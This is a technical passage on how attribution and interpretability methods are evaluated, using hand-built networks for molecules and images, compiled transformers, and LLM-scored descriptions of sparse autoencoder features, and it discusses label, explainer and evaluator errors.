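mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢW_from) ⊙ ReLU(xⱼW_to) ⊙ ReLU(eᵢⱼW_e),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The three factors check the sender, the receiver and the bond, and a message gets through only if all three checks succeed. The receiving atom adds up its messages and a bias, then applies ReLU. With a bias of −3, for example, the result is positive only if at least four neighbours match. Later layers combine such results into larger structures, and the biggest network has seven layers. One of the smallest, for Pattern 12, needs a single layer. It looks for a carbon with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to another atom.

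Matuszek and colleagues checked the networks on molecules from the public database PubChem. For each motif, they sampled up to 5 million molecules that contain it, up to 5 million random ones that don't, and up to 5 million that lack it but share at least half of its structural fingerprint. They tested every network on more than 5 million negatives, and none made a mistake. Model error is therefore unlikely, though this isn't a formal proof, and the researchers had loosened some motif definitions to fit what such networks can compute.

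The reference marks every atom in every occurrence of the motif. On molecules with the motif, the score is the AUC for ranking motif atoms above the other atoms. On molecules without it, an explanation passes if no atom's attribution is an outlier. The table gives the average AUCs for two versions of each network that differ only in the last step, the readout.

| Explainer | Maximum readout | Product readout |
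|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |

SubgraphX searches for an important connected piece of the molecule, and PGExplainer trains a small network to score the edges. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer scored exactly 0.5 on 13 of the 14 motifs, the same score an explainer would get by giving every atom the same value. Such an explainer would also pass the test on molecules without the motif, so passing it is little evidence that an explainer works. PGExplainer failed that test on only one of 140,000 molecules, and the other explainers tested this way never failed.

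Because the weights are readable, Matuszek and colleagues could find out why PGExplainer did so badly. It scores an edge from the final activations of the two atoms it joins, and in these networks most atoms end with activations of zero, so it often cannot distinguish relevant edges from irrelevant ones. On Pattern 12, where it did well, it had learned to detect only the carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen. This shortcut usually works because that carbon nearly always has the required third neighbour as well. In the rare molecules where that neighbour is missing, the network correctly finds no motif, but PGExplainer highlights the carbon anyway. If the network had been trained instead, a chemist could easily have attributed this explainer error to it.

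Shapley value sampling has a simpler weakness. It ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules with the largest motif, and it did better with more samples. Its scores are also less certain than those of the gradient methods, because it needs so much computation that it was tested on only 100 molecules of each kind per motif.

### The same rule with a different readout

Both readouts start from a number pᵢ for each atom, the product of its final features. On a real molecule, pᵢ is at least 1 if atom i completes the motif and 0 otherwise. The readouts are

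r₁ = max pᵢ

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Π ReLU(1 − pᵢ)),

where Π multiplies over all atoms. Both are positive exactly when some atom completes the motif, so the decision rule is the same. Yet on one motif, the AUC of Integrated Gradients rises from 0.870 with r₁ to 1.000 with r₂, while the plain gradient falls to 0.5 on every motif.

The plain gradient fails because, with one matching atom, r₂ is 1 − ReLU(1 − p), the flat function from the first section. A real motif puts p on the flat part of this function, where the gradient is zero.

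Integrated Gradients does worse with r₁ when a molecule contains the motif more than once. Suppose two copies reach values of 1 and 2. As the inputs rise from the baseline, the larger copy always determines the maximum, so it gets all the credit, even though the reference marks both copies. With r₂, two equal copies whose values rise together from 0 to 1 get half the credit each.

When the copies are unequal, Integrated Gradients is right about r₁ because the smaller copy never affects the output along the path, so the low score is a target mismatch. When the copies are equal, the maximum has no well-defined gradient, and the software assigns all the credit to one copy. That is an explainer error even by the method's own standards, since Integrated Gradients is supposed to treat interchangeable features alike.

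Changing the readout also does not violate the implementation invariance axiom, which applies only to networks with identical outputs on every input. The two versions make the same decision about every real molecule, but their outputs differ for the fractional atoms that Integrated Gradients evaluates between the baseline and the molecule.

Fractional atoms also explain most of the method's remaining errors. Pattern 4 includes a nitrogen bonded to three carbons, and in some molecules this nitrogen has a fourth carbon that isn't part of the motif. The network uses one set of features for nitrogens with three carbons and another for nitrogens with four. Each message is a product of three inputs, so a fraction α of the way along the path from the blank baseline it equals α³, and the feature that detects four carbons is

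ReLU(4α³ − 3).

The feature stays at zero until α reaches about 0.91. Near the end of the path, increasing any of the four carbons raises the feature, which raises the output. The extra carbon therefore gets credit, and in one molecule it gets more than some atoms of the motif. About 15% of the molecules with Pattern 4 had an imperfect ranking.

Removing the fourth carbon completely doesn't change the prediction, because the other set of features takes over. If the carbon is only partly present, neither set works and the output drops to zero. The network uses this carbon to choose between two ways of reaching the same answer. The reference leaves it out because it records only the decision rule, whereas Integrated Gradients responds to how the network computes its answer.

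Matuszek and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful. The attributions are correct by the method's own definition, but that is a weak defence if the explanation is for a chemist, because no molecule contains 97% of a carbon atom and two networks that agree on all molecules cannot differ in what they show about chemistry. Whether this counts as target mismatch or explainer error depends on what the developer says the heatmap means.

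Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, shows that models can implement the same decision rule in very different ways. A model can add modulo p using a table with a separate entry for every pair of numbers, or using one rule shared by all pairs, with identical answers and identical confidence. For p = 5, the table allows 100 independent small changes to the predictions, while the shared rule allows only 4. An explanation of what the model computes should be the same for both implementations, but an explanation of how it does so should differ.

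### A network built to mislead Integrated Gradients

Matuszek and colleagues used these findings to build another network for Pattern 12, with six layers instead of one. The first layer detects the parts of the motif and also computes a feature that is active on every atom with a neighbour, which carries almost no information. The next four layers pass the motif signals along, but only if a neighbouring atom has this feature. This condition always holds in a molecule with any bonds, so the decisions don't change. The last layer combines the signals.

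A small function shows why this spreads the attribution. Let x be the motif signal, and let y and z be 1 if each of two neighbouring atoms is present. Compare

f = x and g = x · min(1, y + z).

The functions f and g are equal whenever at least one neighbour is present. From a baseline of zeros to the input (1, 1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x all the credit for f. For g, it gives x only 0.75 and each neighbour 0.125, because the neighbours limit the output during the first half of the path. Yet removing either neighbour alone from the real input does not change g's output.

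Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules with the motif on the original network, but in only 7.6% of molecules on the new one. The average AUC was still 0.97, so reporting only the average would have made the change look minor. Similar changes to the implementation improved PGExplainer's results in some cases and worsened them in others. It was perfect on one version of the Pattern 12 network, but on only 5% of molecules on another.

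They also set a more conventional type of graph network by hand to detect molecules that contain both a bonded fluorine and a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen. It classified about a million molecules without error, but no explainer had an average AUC above 0.79. This is partly because the network represents both an oxygen atom and a blank input as zeros. With a blank baseline, Integrated Gradients therefore gives the oxygen no credit, even though the rule requires it.

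The test on negative molecules also gave misleading results here. In a molecule with fluorine alone, the fluorine raises the network's output without reaching the threshold, so a correct explanation may highlight the fluorine and fail the test. Integrated Gradients passed on only 15% of these molecules, while PGExplainer passed on all of them by returning zeros. Knowing the model's rule doesn't prevent this evaluator error.

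### Counting pixels and adding up formulas

Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Their hand-set convolutional network counts the pixels of certain colours and outputs the most common of those colours. To detect a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately and requires all three to match. The reference is every pixel in the coloured patches, since each adds equally to a count. An explainer passes if its F1 score against this reference is at least 0.5.

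Integrated Gradients passed with the images' real background, a dark grey, as its baseline and failed with black, a common default. The reference depends on what counts as background, so an explanation relative to black explains something slightly different. LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often marked evidence for a colour as evidence against it, or the reverse.

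The design also let them measure an evaluator error directly. They built a version of the network that reacts unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. The correlation between the insertion tests' ranking of the explainers and the reference ranking was 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours and 0.02 when it reacted to them. For deletion tests, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

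With a third kind of model, researchers can read off the size of each feature's contribution as well as whether it matters. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, use models that are sums of separate parts:

F(x) = Σ fⱼ(x_Dⱼ),

where Dⱼ is the set of features that part j uses. The value of fⱼ is that part's true contribution. If a part uses two features, such as x₁x₂, there is no single right way to divide its value between them, so an algorithm called MatchEffects compares the explainer's total for both features with the value of the part. This is fair, but it hides some errors. If the true joint contribution is 2, attributions of 1 and 1 score the same as attributions of 50 and −48.

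Carmichael and Scheirer also convert the explanations to a common definition of a contribution. SHAP measures contributions relative to the average, so they add the average back. LIME reports the slopes of a linear model, so they multiply each slope by the feature's value. These conversions remove some of the target mismatch, but not all of it. For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the contribution is 1 and the local slope is 2, so LIME would still be off by 1 after the conversion even if it measured the slope correctly.

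In a test of five explainers on 2,000 randomly generated formulas, SHAP came closest to the true contributions. All the explainers became less accurate as the formulas gained features and interactions. The comparison isn't entirely even, because LIME explained only 39% of the formulas and SHAP explained 91%. LIME seemed to improve with more features because, among the large formulas, it succeeded only on the simpler ones. The definition of a contribution also suits SHAP, because when a formula is a sum of single-feature parts, exact SHAP values are the true contributions minus their averages.

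Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, report the same pattern for additive models trained on real data. The researchers read the reference contributions from the trained model itself, so the reference stays accurate even if the model learned the data poorly. On a network that predicts house prices in Boston, the error (one minus the cosine similarity) was 0.001 for SHAP, 0.182 for LIME and 0.431 for MAPLE. MAPLE failed to detect that the network used a variable based on the share of Black residents in an area, which could mislead an audit.

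SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, had an error of 0.209 on the same network. Target mismatch may be part of the reason, since such a method can assign importance to a feature the model ignores if it is correlated with one the model uses. But SHAPR also did worse than SHAP on the random formulas, whose features were independent, so target mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

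### Transformers with a known circuit

Researchers who study language models usually want to know which components carry out a task, so the reference has to describe the computation as well as the rule. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

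One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Its first step marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, and Tracr compiles this into a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. The second step averages the marks up to the current position, and Tracr compiles it into an attention head. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, ½, ⅓, ½. Tracr stores every variable in its own dimensions, so a researcher can check whether a method finds the right head and what it carries.

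Two programs that implement the same rule can have different reference explanations. Lžičař compiled two programs that detect an a followed by a b, one direct and one two-step, into transformers. The transformers gave the same outputs at all 98 positions in the 30 binary sequences tested, but they computed different intermediate results.

Compiled transformers look little like trained ones, because most of their weights are zero and they never store several features in overlapping directions. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train a new transformer to contain the compiled one's circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they replace a component's activations on one input with its activations on another, make the same swap in the compiled transformer, and penalise any difference between the two networks'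 outputs. They also swap activations in the components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output, because otherwise those components could carry out part of the program.

InterpBench contains 86 such models, 85 of them based on programs. On the 16 main ones, a circuit-finding method called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over components. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their training had left the models with very small gradients, which may have put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage because it relies on gradients. The reference circuit is also less certain than in a compiled model. When they overwrote activations with zeros, some components outside the circuit affected the output, which could mean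 that the circuit is incomplete or that zeros are a poor test.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended InterpBench by training transformers for 30 more programs and keeping the 8 that passed a check on how well they reproduced the original. The new benchmark therefore favours programs that this kind of training can reproduce. On 16 test cases, an adapted PGExplainer identified the circuit's connections with a median AUC of 0.950. PGExplainer's near-chance results on molecules came from its reliance on final activations, whereas the adapted version works from the transformer's weights.

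Language models can now write such test networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received the source code of a game and wrote the weights of a network to play it, with notes on their design. This could make networks with a known mechanism much easier to produce, although someone would have to check that the weights work as the notes describe. The networks are no more realistic than compiled ones, and one used only 815 of its 20,486 weights.

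### Do the errors carry over to trained models?

The main objection to all these tests is that explainers may fail at a different rate on trained models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this among the open concerns about synthetic benchmarks. Matuszek and colleagues accept the objection. They make no claim about how common the failures are in trained networks, and they warn against using WOMBAT to rank explainers.

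Zhang and colleagues reply that their test is only meant to refute claims that an explainer works on any convolutional network. One network on which the explainer fails disproves such a claim, but passing the test does not prove it. This reasoning is logically sound, but most users only need an explainer that works on their own network.

Gupta and colleagues argue that small models with a single task are the easy case, so a method that fails on them will not succeed on a large language model. Carmichael and Scheirer make a similar argument about additive models, which have fewer interactions than ordinary networks. This argument holds if the failure comes from something that gets worse with size, as interactions probably do, but not if it comes from how the researchers built the model. For example, PGExplainer had trouble with final activations of zero, and subnetwork probing may have had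 trouble with unusually small gradients, but a trained network may have neither problem.

Another reply is to make the test models more realistic. Gupta and colleagues found that when they removed the components ACDC had rejected, their models' accuracy responded more like that of ordinarily trained models than the compiled models' accuracy did. This is useful evidence about ACDC, but it may not extend to other methods. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) go further in *Sparse Transformer* and train a small language model on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 can be active at a time, so the layer's output is a sum of a few known vectors.

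They used these vectors to compare a sparse autoencoder with a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest learned one was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. The test favors the transcoder, which has the same structure as the layer and also receives the layer's input. An ordinary language model doesn't have this structure, so the transcoder's advantage may be smaller there.

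Tracing each failure to its cause is the most useful reply, because researchers can then look for that cause in a trained model without knowing its decision rule. For PGExplainer, they could count how many atoms have the same final activations in a trained network. For Integrated Gradients, they could look for atoms that gain credit along the path even though removing them from the real molecule doesn't change the output. They would need to remove atoms in groups as well as one at a time to allow for redundancy.

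## Whose errors count when language models write and grade explanations?

In a hand-built network, researchers can read the whole calculation, so they can trace an explainer's failure to its cause. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have too many features for people to check one by one, so researchers use language models to describe the features and grade the descriptions. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with neurons instead of SAE features. GPT-4 described what activated each neuron of GPT-2, then predicted the neuron's activity on text from the description alone. A low score may be due to the feature, the description, the grader or the reference label the grader used.

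### From a feature to a score

The tester picks a feature and some text that activates it, a writer model describes the feature, and a scorer model tests the description on other text. Four common scores give the scorer different tasks:

- For simulation, the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- For detection, the scorer decides which excerpts activate the feature.
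- For fuzzing, the scorer sees excerpts with some tokens marked, and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.
- For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each excerpt expresses the described concept, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

Simulation comes from Bills and colleagues, detection and fuzzing from Paulo and colleagues, and purity from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. To compute purity, the tester drops the excerpts rated 1 and ranks the rest by how strongly they activate the feature. Let pⱼ be the share of the top j excerpts that express the concept, and rⱼ the share of all concept excerpts that are in the top j. Purity is the average precision,

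AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) pⱼ.

If the ratings in order of activation are 2, 0, 2, 0, precision is 1 at the first concept excerpt and 2/3 at the second, so purity is 0.83.

The same description can do well on one score and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection.

### Errors at each step

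Only features that are active somewhere in the test text can get a score. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B. When they cut the text into pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the features never became active. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training the SAE, only 5% stayed inactive. An average score therefore leaves out some rare features, and how many depends on the length of the pieces.

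A feature can also behave less consistently than its best examples suggest. In a TopK SAE, a feature that barely ranks among the k most active can switch off when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that this happens systematically, mostly to rare features. A description of the meaning will then fail on some rewordings, even if the writer model described the feature's examples perfectly.

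The description depends on which examples the writer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed the writer only the strongest activations, it wrote specific descriptions that missed many weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range produced descriptions that covered more but were sometimes too broad. A tester who scores descriptions on only the strongest activations will not notice the weaker ones they miss. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4's own scoring had placed in the top 0.6%. Their precision was 0.64 and their recall 0.50, so more than a third of the activations they predicted did not occur, and they missed half of those that did.

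The writer can also describe good examples badly. Puri and colleagues report a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". Texts that a language model wrote about belts did not reliably activate the feature. Purity was still high, because the word "belt" does occur in the text that activates the feature most.

Training a writer to get high scores can widen such gaps. Puri and colleagues studied a writer that earlier researchers had trained on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. They compared the top tenth of its descriptions, by simulation score, with a random sample. The top tenth were only marginally better on two of the study's other measures and had lower purity.

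Some low scores come from target mismatch, where an explanation describes something the score doesn't test. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model output words about reputation, although no simple pattern describes the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. A correct description of the feature's effect could still do badly on all four scores, since they all test what activates a feature.

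### An audit of descriptions that scored zero

Some pipelines skip the prediction step and compare a new description with a stored one. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe the SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model receives a feature's direction in place of a word and has to produce the feature's description from Neuronpedia, a public website of mostly machine-written descriptions. For 1,550 features left out of training, a judge (GPT-4.1-mini) rated the similarity of the new and stored descriptions from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The design is the same as comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline, except that the reference usually comes from a language model instead of a human expert.

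Li and colleagues then examined by hand 100 descriptions that the judge had scored 0.

| Finding | Definition | Share | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor stored label | The label partly or wholly misdescribes the text that activates the feature | 43.5% | Label error |
| Plain writer error | The new description is wrong, and none of the other categories accounts for it | 27% | Explainer error |
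| Rarely active feature | The feature is active less than 0.001% of the time, which leaves few examples to learn from | 18% | Explainer error |
| Wrong judgement | The judge rejected an acceptable description over slight differences from the label | 11% | Evaluator error |

In one case, a feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained writer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the stored label wrongly described technical terms about computation. The judge gave the writer's description a zero because it didn't match the label.

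Li and colleagues highlight the 27% as the share of genuine errors, but they also class the rare-feature cases as explainer errors, which brings the total to 45%. A description that is wrong because there were too few examples is still wrong for the person who relies on it. The percentages are also imprecise. With 100 cases, sampling error alone gives the 27% a 95% range of roughly 19% to 36%.

The audit covered only zeros, so it cannot show how often a high score is wrong. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 descriptions and gives 100 of them a zero, 45 of which are explainer errors. If it gives another 600 a perfect score and a tenth of those repeat a wrong label, an audit of the zeros would miss those 60 errors. Descriptions that repeat wrong labels are likely here because the writer learned from the same kind of labels used to test it. The judge is also told, "If unsure between 4 and 5, choose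 5", where 5 is the top rating. Li and colleagues conclude that automated metrics may underestimate their writers. That is true of the zeros, but the average score could be too high or too low.

They also used a simulation score, which needs no stored label and has a maximum of 100. The stored "gold" labels scored 43.3, while two versions of Llama-3.1-8B trained to describe its own features scored 45.1 and 45.6. Some other writers scored below the labels, including one trained from Qwen3-8B, at 40.6. No writer could have beaten the labels on the judge's score, because a label always matches itself.

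A model trained to copy labels can improve on them if the labelling mistakes are haphazard, because it cannot predict those mistakes from the feature's direction. It learns the general pattern and leaves many of the mistakes out. Li and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the labels, and the audit supports this explanation. But the simulator had itself learned from Neuronpedia labels, so it may also predict better from descriptions in the typical Neuronpedia style, which a model trained on the labels would follow more consistently than the labels themselves do. The advantage is only about two points, so a small benefit from familiar wording could account for it.

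### How far judges agree with people

To check the judge, Li and colleagues gave one annotator 100 pairs of cases. For each pair, the annotator decided which new description better matched its stored label, or called a tie. The judge's ratings implied the same answer in 64% of pairs and the opposite preference in 3%. The main text reports 81.25% agreement, which includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the annotator called a tie but the judge's ratings differed by 0.25. Neither figure measures whether the labels were right, because the annotator compared descriptions with labels, not with the text that activated the features.

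Agreement rates can also look high because one answer is much more common. Puri and colleagues compared cheaper judges with GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings of whether a text expressed a concept. GPT-4o mini gave the same rating as GPT-4o about 88% of the time. But GPT-4o rated the concept absent in 85% of all the ratings, so a judge that always answered "absent" would have done nearly as well. GPT-4o mini matched 79% of GPT-4o's "clearly present" ratings and only 45% of its "partially present" ones. Purity discards the partial cases, so these disagreements change which texts count towards the score.

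*C2R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, reports that its judge, GPT-5-mini, matched people 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and the judge and the people said yes equally often, only about one answer in 18 was a yes. A judge that always said no would then have matched people about 94% of the time. The correlation is more useful because a judge can't score well on it by always saying no. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 gave scores that correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with the originals, so the results do not depend heavily on which of the two is the judge, but related models may share mistakes.

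Two studies suggest that the scores measure something real. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAE features that reappear after retraining from a new random start with features that do not. Perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times more common among those that reappear. The other features often respond to letter patterns, capitals or punctuation, so part of this gap may arise because such patterns are harder for language models to describe or check.

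### Running the same features through different pipelines

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the scores depend on choices that most papers make once and then leave alone. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to about 270 features in each experiment. They varied four choices, one at a time:

- the corpus (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia or computer code);
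- the sampled examples, with five random draws of 10 texts from the 100 that activated the feature most;
- the writer model (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording, by comparing each description with three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC),

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's scores when the pipeline changes. Suppose the pipeline moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.1. If the features differ from one another by 0.3, the ICC is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. If they differ by only 0.1, it is 0.5. A low ICC can therefore mean that scores move a lot or that the features all score about the same. The table gives the results for Pythia and then Apertus.

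| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sampled examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Writer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same feature vary as much as scores for different features. Rewording a description usually made little difference, although Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the descriptions for Pythia instead, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

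Drawing new samples of text changed the scores a lot even when the description stayed the same. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. This spread must come from the scoring, not from the model that wrote the descriptions.

Across all the Pythia features, the average simulation score was 0.52 for one draw and −0.12 for another. If each feature had its own independent sample, averages over some 240 features would be unlikely to differ by more than a few hundredths. Ranking the draws by average score gives the same order on Apertus. A possible cause is that each draw picked texts of the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. Any bias in the scorer, such as giving later texts lower numbers, would then raise or lower all the scores in a draw together.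 Four of the algebra feature's five scores are within 0.1 of the average for their draw.

Even with these shared shifts removed, the published figures imply an ICC for simulation of about 0.1 on Pythia and less on Apertus, which is still very poor. Small samples probably explain much of the remaining unreliability. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for each token, but the prompt they print calls for one number per text. With 10 texts, correlations from random guesses would have a standard deviation of 0.33.

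Detection scores were fairly steady across draws despite their low ICC. The algebra feature scored 0.65 in all five draws. Across the Pythia features, scores typically varied by about 0.05 between draws, which is the effect of one changed answer when the scorer classifies 10 active and 10 inactive texts. The ICC is low because most features scored close to 0.6, so they differed little from one another.

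Fuzzing did poorly in every test, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using it alone. Its scores averaged 0.50 to 0.57, hardly better than guessing, so the scorer could barely do the task in this set-up. These results are weak evidence against fuzzing in general, since fuzzing agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' study.

### Why SAE architecture counted for so little

To compare the pipeline's effect on scores with that of the SAEs, van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE architectures with everything else fixed. They then estimated how much of the variance came from each source. The table gives the percentages for Pythia, then Apertus.

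| Score | Corpus | Sampled examples | Writer model | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together accounted for more variation than architecture in every score. This comparison favours the pipeline, because it adds up four sources and compares them with one. For detection on Apertus, architecture mattered more than the writer model or the wording. The percentages add up to about 100 but leave out differences between features, so they are not shares of all the variation in the scores.

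An architectural difference can be detectable even if it accounts for a small share of variance. Researchers who compare architectures usually average scores over many features, which reduces noise that is independent for each feature. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average over 250 features has a standard error of only about 0.02. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.76 for a standard SAE and 0.60 for a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes. A team that put both through the same pipeline could detect a gap that large. It would still have to choose a metric, since the Matryoshka SAE scored slightly higher on detection.

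Averaging does not remove errors that affect all features alike. If one paper used the draw with an average of 0.52 and another used the draw with an average of −0.12, the difference between them would be four times the gap between the two architectures. The warning from van der Ben and colleagues is therefore most convincing for comparisons across papers.

On Apertus, for example, the paper reports average detection of 0.70 for the BatchTopK architecture and 0.62 for each of the other two. Its experiment on writer models also scored the BatchTopK SAE on the Pile with descriptions by Gemini Flash, and the average there was 0.62. The two pipelines were the same as far as the paper describes them, so whatever differed between them changed the score as much as the apparent difference in architecture did.

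The study leaves out one source of error, because the scorer never changed. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did. The SAEs for Pythia came from SAEBench, a benchmark suite whose own rerun noise is the subject of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

### When a difference between corpora is real

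A feature that scores differently on Wikipedia and on computer code may behave differently on the two, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. One Pythia feature got a description about bacteria and infection from the Pile (simulation score 0.87) and one about computer viruses from code (0.79). Both descriptions may be right, if the feature responds to a broad idea of infection. The share of variance attributed to the corpus is therefore an upper limit on the error from choosing a corpus.

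They argue that much of it is still error, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, both general web text. On simulation, the ten best features on one corpus were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best on the other. This is suggestive but not decisive, because the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so the two corpora are not interchangeable. The overlap is also hard to estimate. With about 190 features active in all four corpora, chance alone would put an average of only half a feature in both top tens.

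Another feature, from Apertus, is harder to interpret. Its descriptions were about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. The feature may respond to four unrelated things, or the score may be too lenient to reject a wrong description. We can't tell which, because each description was scored only on its own corpus. Scoring all four descriptions on all four corpora would help distinguish the two. If the assembly-language description also scored about 0.8 on Wikipedia, where there is hardly any assembly language, the score would be too lenient.

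## How can the scoring metric itself be tested?

A metric that gives similar scores to four unrelated descriptions of one feature may be too lenient, but the scores alone cannot prove it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed two concepts from psychological testing to test the metric instead of the explainer. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. They could not test validity directly because they did not know the correct explanations, so they tested reliability and argued that an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

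The reverse does not hold, because a metric can repeat the same mistake every time. Write a score as

score = q + b + e,

where q is the quality of the explanation, b is a bias that stays the same on every run, and e is noise that changes from run to run. If the three are independent, then

reliability = (Var q + Var b) / (Var q + Var b + Var e),

while the squared correlation between the score and the quality is Var q divided by the same total. Suppose the variances of q, b and e are 1, 8 and 1. The reliability is 0.9, which is excellent by the usual standards, but the score's correlation with quality is only √0.1, or about 0.32. Averaging over many runs would remove the noise and leave the bias.

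### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR10 and compared four explainers with an edge detector. They used a deletion metric, in both removal orders, and a metric called faithfulness, which correlates each pixel's attribution with the change in output when that pixel alone is replaced. They then asked whether a metric ranks the explainers in the same order on every image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

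α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement between the images' rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable when applied to individual heatmaps. A developer who compares explainers on a few images could therefore get a different winner on the next few. The researchers also found that the metrics did not measure the same underlying notion of fidelity, and that details such as the replacement colour affected the results.

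Even a perfect metric can have a low alpha. If one explainer is better on half the images and another is better on the rest, a perfect metric will rank them differently from image to image, and alpha will be about 0. A metric that only rewards smooth heatmaps could have an alpha close to 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses this test and another from Tomsett and colleagues, which checks whether images that score high with one explainer also score high with the others. A perfect metric could fail the second test too, if different explainers do badly on different images.

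Rerunning the metric on the same explanation avoids this ambiguity. Tomsett and colleagues' scores could have changed on a rerun, because one version of their metrics replaced pixels with random colours and the faithfulness metric used a random sample of 100 pixels. They nevertheless considered reruns irrelevant because their explainers and network contained no randomness.

### Explanations read from a decision tree

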